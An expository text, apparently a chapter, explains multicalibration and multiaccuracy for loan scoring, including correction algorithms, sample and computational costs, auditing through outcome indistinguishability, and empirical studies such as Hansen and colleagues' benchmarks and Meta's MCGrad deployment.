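In the remedy that Roth and colleagues offer Kasey, a bank corrects its scores for a group after somebody names the group. Four years earlier, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues had shown how to make such corrections in advance for every group in a long list. They see the result, multicalibration, as a compromise between calibration for a few large groups and individual calibration, which a bank generally can't achieve because it can't learn p\*.

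### Calibration on every set in a collection

The bank begins by choosing a collection C of sets of people. A simple rule must pick out each set from the files, such as "renters under 30 who have never missed a payment", and each set must contain at least a share γ of all applicants. The sets can overlap, so one applicant may belong to thousands of them. A model is α-multicalibrated on C if, for every set S in C and every score v,

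| average of p\*(x) over the people in S who score v − v | ≤ α,

after leaving out at most a share α of the people in S. The condition mentions p\*, but only its average over many people, which the bank can estimate from the share who repay.

The strength of the guarantee depends on which sets the collection C contains. If C contains only the set of men and the set of women, the condition is approximate group calibration. If C contained every possible set, including each person alone, the condition would be individual calibration with a tolerance of α. The true probabilities satisfy the condition for any C.

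Multiaccuracy is a weaker condition, which ignores score levels and asks only for the right average on each set:

| average of f(x) over S − average of p\*(x) over S | ≤ α.

If everyone in S has a true probability of 0.5, a model that predicts 1 for half of them and 0 for the other half is multiaccurate on S, although it gives opposite predictions to people with the same true probability.

The earlier logistic regression model of a thousand borrowers was multiaccurate on owners, renters, people who had missed a payment and people who hadn't, since it predicted the right number of repayments in each set. It isn't multicalibrated on them, because 80 per cent of renters with a score of 0.60 repay. These are the 100 reliable renters the bank was turning away. A bank that required multicalibration with α = 0.05 would have to raise their scores to at least 0.75, the cut-off for a loan, even though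 nobody had listed "renters who have never missed a payment" as a set.

Multicalibration allows scores to differ between groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of a company that predicts genetic disorders. Tay-Sachs disease is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population, and the predictions should reflect that. But the company shouldn't base its predictions on ancestry alone, and multicalibration would make it look for further differences among the people in each population.

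### Two rounds of correction

The algorithm starts with any scores and looks for a set in C whose members with a particular score repay at a rate different from that score. It shifts those members' scores by the difference and searches again. Since few people share exactly the same score, it groups scores into narrow bands.

In the earlier pool of 100 applicants, 50 have a true probability of 0.9 and 50 have 0.3. Suppose everyone starts with a score of 0.6, the applicants with a steady income are exactly the 50 at 0.9, C contains only the sets "everyone" and "steady income", and outcomes match the probabilities.

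Among everyone with a score of 0.6, 60 out of 100 repay, so the first check passes. Among people with a steady income and a score of 0.6, 45 out of 50 repay, so the algorithm raises their scores by 0.3. When the algorithm checks everyone again, the only people who still score 0.6 are the 50 without a steady income. Only 15 of them repay, so it lowers their scores by 0.3, and all the checks then pass.

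| | Score with steady income | Score without | Average squared distance from p\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.09 |
| After round 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.045 |
| After round 2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 |

C contained no set for people without a steady income, but the algorithm still identified them because the first correction left no one else with their score.

### Why the process ends

Each correction brings the scores closer to p\*, although the algorithm never sees p\*. Suppose it shifts the scores of a set T of n people by δ. The total squared distance from p\* then falls by

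Σ (p\* − f)² − Σ (p\* − f − δ)² = 2δ · Σ (p\* − f) − nδ²,

where the sums run over the people in T. The individual values of p\* have cancelled out, leaving only their sum. If δ equals the average of p\* − f over T, the right-hand side is nδ², which is always positive. In round 1 it was 50 × 0.3² = 4.5, half of the initial total of 9. In practice the bank has to estimate δ from outcomes, but the distance still falls as long as the error in its estimate is smaller than the gap it is correcting.

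As with Reconcile, there is only so much error to remove, because the total squared distance can't exceed the number of applicants, N. The algorithm ignores gaps much smaller than α and parts of sets with fewer than about α²γN people, so each correction removes at least something of the order of α⁴γN. It therefore makes at most about

1/(α⁴γ)

corrections, ignoring constants. For α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05 that is 200,000, though the example needed two.

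The same argument limits the size of the finished model, which consists of the starting scores and a list of corrections. If a program of size s can decide who belongs to each set in C, the model's size is at most about s/(α⁴γ). This limit doesn't depend on how complicated p\* is or how many sets C contains.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a bank can also start from its best existing model and make it multicalibrated while adding less than 6α to its average squared distance from p\*. At α = 0.1 this guarantee is uninformative, because it allows an increase of almost 0.6, while giving everyone a score of 0.5 results in an average squared distance of at most 0.25. The identity above is more reassuring because it implies that any large correction to the scores must make them much more accurate.

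### How many people does it take?

The 2018 algorithm needs a sample of the order of

log|C| / (α^5.5 γ^1.5),

where |C| is the number of sets. For α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05 this is about 28 million times log|C|, again without constants. The number of sets matters little, since a million sets need only twice as many people as a thousand. The tolerance and the minimum size matter much more. Part of the cost arises because the algorithm chooses each check after seeing the results of earlier ones, and so can end up chasing accidents in the sample. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit this with methods from differential privacy, which restrict how much any one person's data can affect the answers.

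*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) uses a related measure of error, ε, which is the average gap over score levels for the worst set. It proves that the best possible method needs a number of people that grows as 1/ε³, compared with 1/ε² for ordinary calibration. The 2018 algorithm requires 1/ε⁷ on the same measure. At ε = 0.05, these expressions equal 8,000, 400 and 1.3 billion. If there are only a few fixed sets, 1/ε² is enough for multicalibration too, because the bank can divide people by which sets they belong to and use the repayment rate in each division.

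With 8,000 people, the guarantee is weak for minorities, because a group's error counts towards ε in proportion to the group's size. A group that makes up 5 per cent of applicants can add at most 0.05 to the measure, even if every score in it is as wrong as possible. To keep the average error within such a group below 0.1, the bank needs ε = 0.005, and therefore about eight million people.

The methods that first reached the 1/ε³ rate gave people random scores, so two identical applicants could get different ones. Randomness can also hide errors. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, describe two equally common kinds of people, one certain to have the label and the other certain not to. A forecaster gives people of the first kind a score of 2/3 with probability 2/3 and a score of 1/3 otherwise, and swaps the two scores for people of the second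 kind. Two thirds of the people who score 2/3 have the label, as do one third of those who score 1/3, so the scores are perfectly calibrated even though a score can differ from a person's true probability by as much as 2/3.

Noarov and Roth prove that a model with fixed scores can achieve the same rate. Their method measures how often each record occurs in the data. For a common record, the method estimates the repayment rate directly and allows only scores near that estimate. For a rare record, it allows almost any score and fixes the random draw in advance. So a person with a common record gets a score close to her true probability, while a person with a unique record gets one fixed draw from a forecast that is right on average.

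### Checking the result

Unlike individual calibration, multicalibration is something a bank or a regulator can test with a finite amount of data, using people whose data the algorithm hasn't used. But if an auditor checks 10,000 combinations of set and score level, some will look wrong by chance. To estimate every repayment rate to within five percentage points, she then needs more than 2,000 people in each combination, instead of the nearly 400 she would need if she were checking only one.

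It can still take a lot of data when the collection is rich and the auditor wants precision. According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026), estimating a model's error to within ε can require more than

√d / (90ε²)

people, where d measures how rich the collection is, even if the auditor has unlimited computing power and the model gives everyone the same score. With d = 100 and ε = 1/1,200, that is 160,000 people.

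Computing time can be a bigger obstacle, because checking the guarantee means searching for a set that fails. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are 77,520 sets defined by four answers, and a computer can check them one at a time. The number of such sets rises to about a billion with 200 features.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that searching for a set that fails the check is equivalent to a known problem, weak agnostic learning. Suppose we mark each person with the difference between her outcome and her score. If a set fails the check, membership in it is correlated with the marks. A weak agnostic learner is an algorithm that finds a rule at least slightly correlated with the marks whenever some rule in the collection is strongly correlated with them. An efficient learner of this kind can be turned into an efficient algorithm for multicalibration, and vice versa. For some collections,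 under standard assumptions in cryptography, the time needed to multicalibrate must grow as some power of the number of sets. In practice, people use ordinary learning methods, such as decision trees, which usually find large errors but don't guarantee that none remain.

### Who is left unprotected

In the earlier example, people have two yes-or-no features and repay exactly when they have one but not both. If C contains only the four sets defined by the value of a single feature, a score of 0.5 for everyone is perfectly multicalibrated, because half the people in each set repay. But that score is wrong by 0.5 for every person. Adding the four combinations of values to C would reveal the error, but with many features there are always larger combinations that the bank hasn't included.

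People in sets smaller than γ have no guarantee of their own, and the bank can't lower γ without collecting more data. The definition also exempts a share α of each set. With α = 0.1, a set of 1,000 people may include 100 whose scores are wrong by any amount. Even where the guarantee applies, it covers only averages over people with the same score, so one person's error can cancel another's.

Multicalibration does not protect against a biased label. In the unequal policing example, the scores of 0.27 and 0.15 are multicalibrated on every collection of sets that can be defined from the file, although the two groups offended equally often. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues say that their method deals with discrimination that arises in learning from data, not with unfairness in the data itself. They add that multicalibration may mean little if the file contains too little information to identify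 a group's qualified members.

If we know how errors enter the labels, we can sometimes correct for them. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) estimates multicalibration error from imperfect labels. In a simulation where the researchers knew how the labels had arisen, the estimate's error shrank in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the sample size, as it would in an ordinary survey. A court could use such a method only if it learned the police's detection rates from a source other than its own records.

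### Outcomes that nobody can tell from real ones

In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork and colleagues approach the problem from the auditor's side. Suppose we toss a weighted coin for each borrower, so that she "repays" with probability f(x), and give an auditor her file with either this simulated outcome or the real one. If the auditor can't tell which she has, she has no evidence against the model. Formally, a model is outcome indistinguishable for a class of tests if, for every test A in the class,

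| P(A says "real" given a real outcome) − P(A says "real" given a simulated one) | ≤ ε.

If the model gives every borrower a score of 0.6, a simple test is to answer "real" whenever a borrower has a steady income and repaid. This happens for 45 per cent of real outcomes and 30 per cent of simulated ones, so the model fails for any ε below 0.15.

The power of such tests depends on what the auditor is allowed to see. Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board that audits predictions of five-year survival.

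| Level of access | What the board sees | Corresponding condition |
|---|---|---|
| None | A patient's file and an outcome | Multiaccuracy |
| Sample | The patient's score as well | Multicalibration |
| Oracle | Also the score the model would give any other patient | Stronger than multicalibration |
| Code | Also the program itself | Stronger than multicalibration |

In the logistic regression example, seeing the score helps the auditor tell real outcomes from simulated ones. If she can only ask whether a borrower is a renter who repaid, the answer is yes for 10 per cent of borrowers, whether the outcomes are real or simulated. If she can also ask whether the renter scored 0.60, the answer is yes for 8 per cent with real outcomes and 6 per cent with simulated ones. In general, a test that picks out a set corresponds to multiaccuracy on that set, and one that also picks out a score corresponds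 to calibration within the set.

An auditor with oracle access can also test sets defined by the model's behaviour. For example, she could rescore each borrower with a different neighbourhood on the file, select those whose score would rise by 0.2, and check whether they repay more often than predicted.

The stricter levels are much harder to satisfy. At the first two levels, some model only about 1/ε² times as large as the tests always passes them, whatever the real outcomes are like. At the oracle level, the size of the known construction grows as q raised to a power of order 1/ε², where q is the number of queries the tests make, which could be around 2¹⁰⁰ for ε = 0.1 and two queries. Dwork and colleagues prove, under plausible assumptions about computation, that no method can keep the model's size modest in every case at the top two levels.

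They take this as scientific support for giving auditors of criminal risk tools the right to query the program, not just a list of its past predictions. The result shows that an auditor who can make queries may find faults that would otherwise stay hidden. But it concerns worst cases, so we can't infer from it how often real risk tools have such faults.

Outcome indistinguishability also suggests what a correct probability could mean if everyone's true probability is 0 or 1. In the earlier example, half the applicants were certain to repay and half were certain to default. If no feasible computation can tell the two halves apart, a score of 0.5 for everyone passes all the auditor's tests. Like Dawid's forecasts, this score is correct relative to what someone could find out. A rejected applicant could not use any of the tests to show that her score should have been 1.

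The guarantee doesn't help someone who is the only person the model misjudges. If an auditor's test singles out one applicant among 100,000, the probabilities in the definition can differ by at most 0.00001, far below any realistic ε, so the model still passes. But a bank can use a large number of tests. Noarov and Roth show that a sample of the order of log|A|/ε² is enough to satisfy |A| tests, so a million tests with ε = 0.01 require about 138,000 people, ignoring constants and smaller factors.

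### What ordinary training already achieves

Before correcting a model, a bank might ask whether it needs to. As Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) report in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt showed in 2019 that calibration within groups may be an inevitable consequence of a model that performs well. A simple version of the argument uses D, the average squared distance between the scores and the true probabilities. In a group that makes up a share q of the population, the average squared distance is at most D/q, so the average calibration error is at most

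√(D/q).

A model that is close to p\* overall must therefore be nearly calibrated in every large group, even if nobody thought about fairness when training it. The guarantee is weak for small groups. If D = 0.01, the limit on the calibration error is 0.14 for a group that makes up half the population, but 0.45 for one that makes up 5 per cent. The bank also cannot measure D from outcomes.

*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) gives another reason for optimism. Correcting a model's predictions on a miscalibrated set lowers its squared error, so if no simple correction can lower the error, no set that such a correction could fix is still miscalibrated. A large enough network may be able to represent the correction, in which case training would find it. But Hansen and colleagues point out that the proof assumes idealised training.

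They studied the question on nine data sets: five of ordinary records, such as income or medical surveys, two of text and two of images. For each data set, they defined between 10 and 20 overlapping groups, such as black women or married people over 60, each containing at least 0.5 per cent of the data. They ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times and measured the calibration error in the worst group.

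They found no statistically significant improvement in general for neural networks trained on ordinary records. The next table gives the worst group's error on MEPS, a survey of about 11,000 people's medical care. The last column shows isotonic regression, a standard method that adjusts scores without using groups.

| Model | No correction | 2018 multicalibration algorithm | Isotonic regression |
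|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.089 |
| Random forest | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.084 |
| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.097 |
| Decision tree | 0.166 | 0.104 | 0.186 |
| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.104 | 0.218 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.122 |

The algorithm helped the three models that were badly calibrated to begin with and slightly harmed the others. Oddly, all six ended with exactly the same error and the same accuracy, 83.5 per cent. This is probably because the researchers let the algorithm use from 5 to 100 per cent of the training data, and the setting they selected for MEPS left none for the original model. Predicting "no" for everyone would have been right about 83 per cent of the time.

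Chance may also explain part of the error in the first three rows. The smallest group the researchers allowed would have about 55 people in MEPS, and the observed rate in a group that size is typically off by about 0.05 even if every score is right.

Correction was more useful on other datasets. On HMDA, a set of American mortgage applications, it reduced the worst group's error by 0.03 to 0.07 for the better models, although choosing the settings with the lowest error lowered a neural network's accuracy by about two percentage points. The label in HMDA is whether the lender accepted the application, so even perfect scores would predict lenders' decisions, not repayment. On text and images, the 2018 algorithm reduced the worst group's error in five of six cases. The largest reduction, from 0.07 to 0.02, was for a network that detects cancer in tissue images. For a network that detects toxic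 comments, the algorithm reduced the error from 0.060 to 0.043, but isotonic regression reduced it to 0.032.

Correction also has practical drawbacks. It works best on data that the original model hasn't used, which leaves less for training. When Hansen and colleagues reused the training data for correction on a data set of credit card customers, the worst group's error rose by 0.05 to 0.1 for many models. The best settings also varied so much between data sets that finding them could take hours.

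These results suggest that a bank with a good model and a short list of large groups should measure the model's calibration in those groups before trying to correct it. The results are weaker evidence about the thousands of overlapping sets that made multicalibration attractive as a substitute for individual calibration, because nobody tested those.

### Multicalibration in production

The largest known deployment is at Meta. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that the company has used on hundreds of models and that produces more than a million predictions a second. An engineer lists features instead of groups. The method then trains a series of decision trees to correct the model's errors. The trees also use the model's own score as a feature, so a tree can pick out people with certain characteristics and a certain range of scores. The method repeats this in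 rounds until the error on set-aside data begins to rise.

*Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (Globus-Harris and Livni Navon, 2026) explains when this kind of method works. If the trees can correct any set in a collection, the resulting model is multiaccurate on that collection. If they can also restrict each correction to a range of scores, the model is multicalibrated, as long as the scores are grouped into bands at the end. Skipping this step can leave a large calibration error, because a tiny change to a score can separate people who previously had the same one.

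Tax and colleagues compared MCGrad with other methods on 11 public data sets, always starting from logistic regression. They measured the strongest statistical evidence of miscalibration in any group, first across a very large number of automatically generated groups, then across fewer than 15 chosen by hand.

| Method | Average reduction, generated groups | Average reduction, chosen groups |
|---|---|---|
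| MCGrad | 56% | 54% |
| A rival tree method from 2025 | 12% | 51% |
| Isotonic regression | 10% | 16% |
| The 2018 algorithm | 1% | 36% |

The older methods received only the chosen groups and did little for people outside them, so protection evidently doesn't spread far beyond the groups a method examines. The rival tree method comes from *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025). In that paper's own experiments, some models needed almost no correction, but correction generally reduced the error.

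The results of Tax and colleagues contradict less than they say the finding of Hansen and colleagues that isotonic regression is often about as good. MCGrad reduced the error by only 3 per cent on MEPS and 4 per cent on the credit card data, where the earlier study had also found little to gain. Its largest reduction, 93 per cent, was on employment records for 3.2 million people, many more than in any of the ordinary data sets in the earlier study. Logistic regression also tends to miss combinations of features, as it did with the reliable renters, so it leaves more for trees to correct than a good neural network would.

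The results from live use don't have that weakness. Meta tested MCGrad on 27 models built from collections of decision trees, whose scores engineers had already recalibrated with a standard method. MCGrad did significantly better on 24 of them. On another platform, it lowered the overall calibration error of 86 per cent of 120 models, with a median reduction of 54 per cent. In a later round of 65 models, however, calibration error rose by at least 26 per cent in the worst-affected tenth. Tax and colleagues examined a sample of the bad results and attributed most of them to engineers' mistakes in setting up the data.

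All the production figures measure average performance over everyone, so they are evidence that the method makes models more accurate, but not that it treats any group better. The gain in accuracy also persuaded people to use the method. Many engineers at Meta struggled to say which groups deserved protection, and they would accept a correction only if it didn't worsen the usual performance measures.

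If trees find the groups, nobody has to list them, but each group still needs a minimum size. By default, MCGrad doesn't let a tree make a separate correction for fewer than 160 past cases, so a borrower with an unusual record still has her score corrected according to the outcomes of at least 160 other people.
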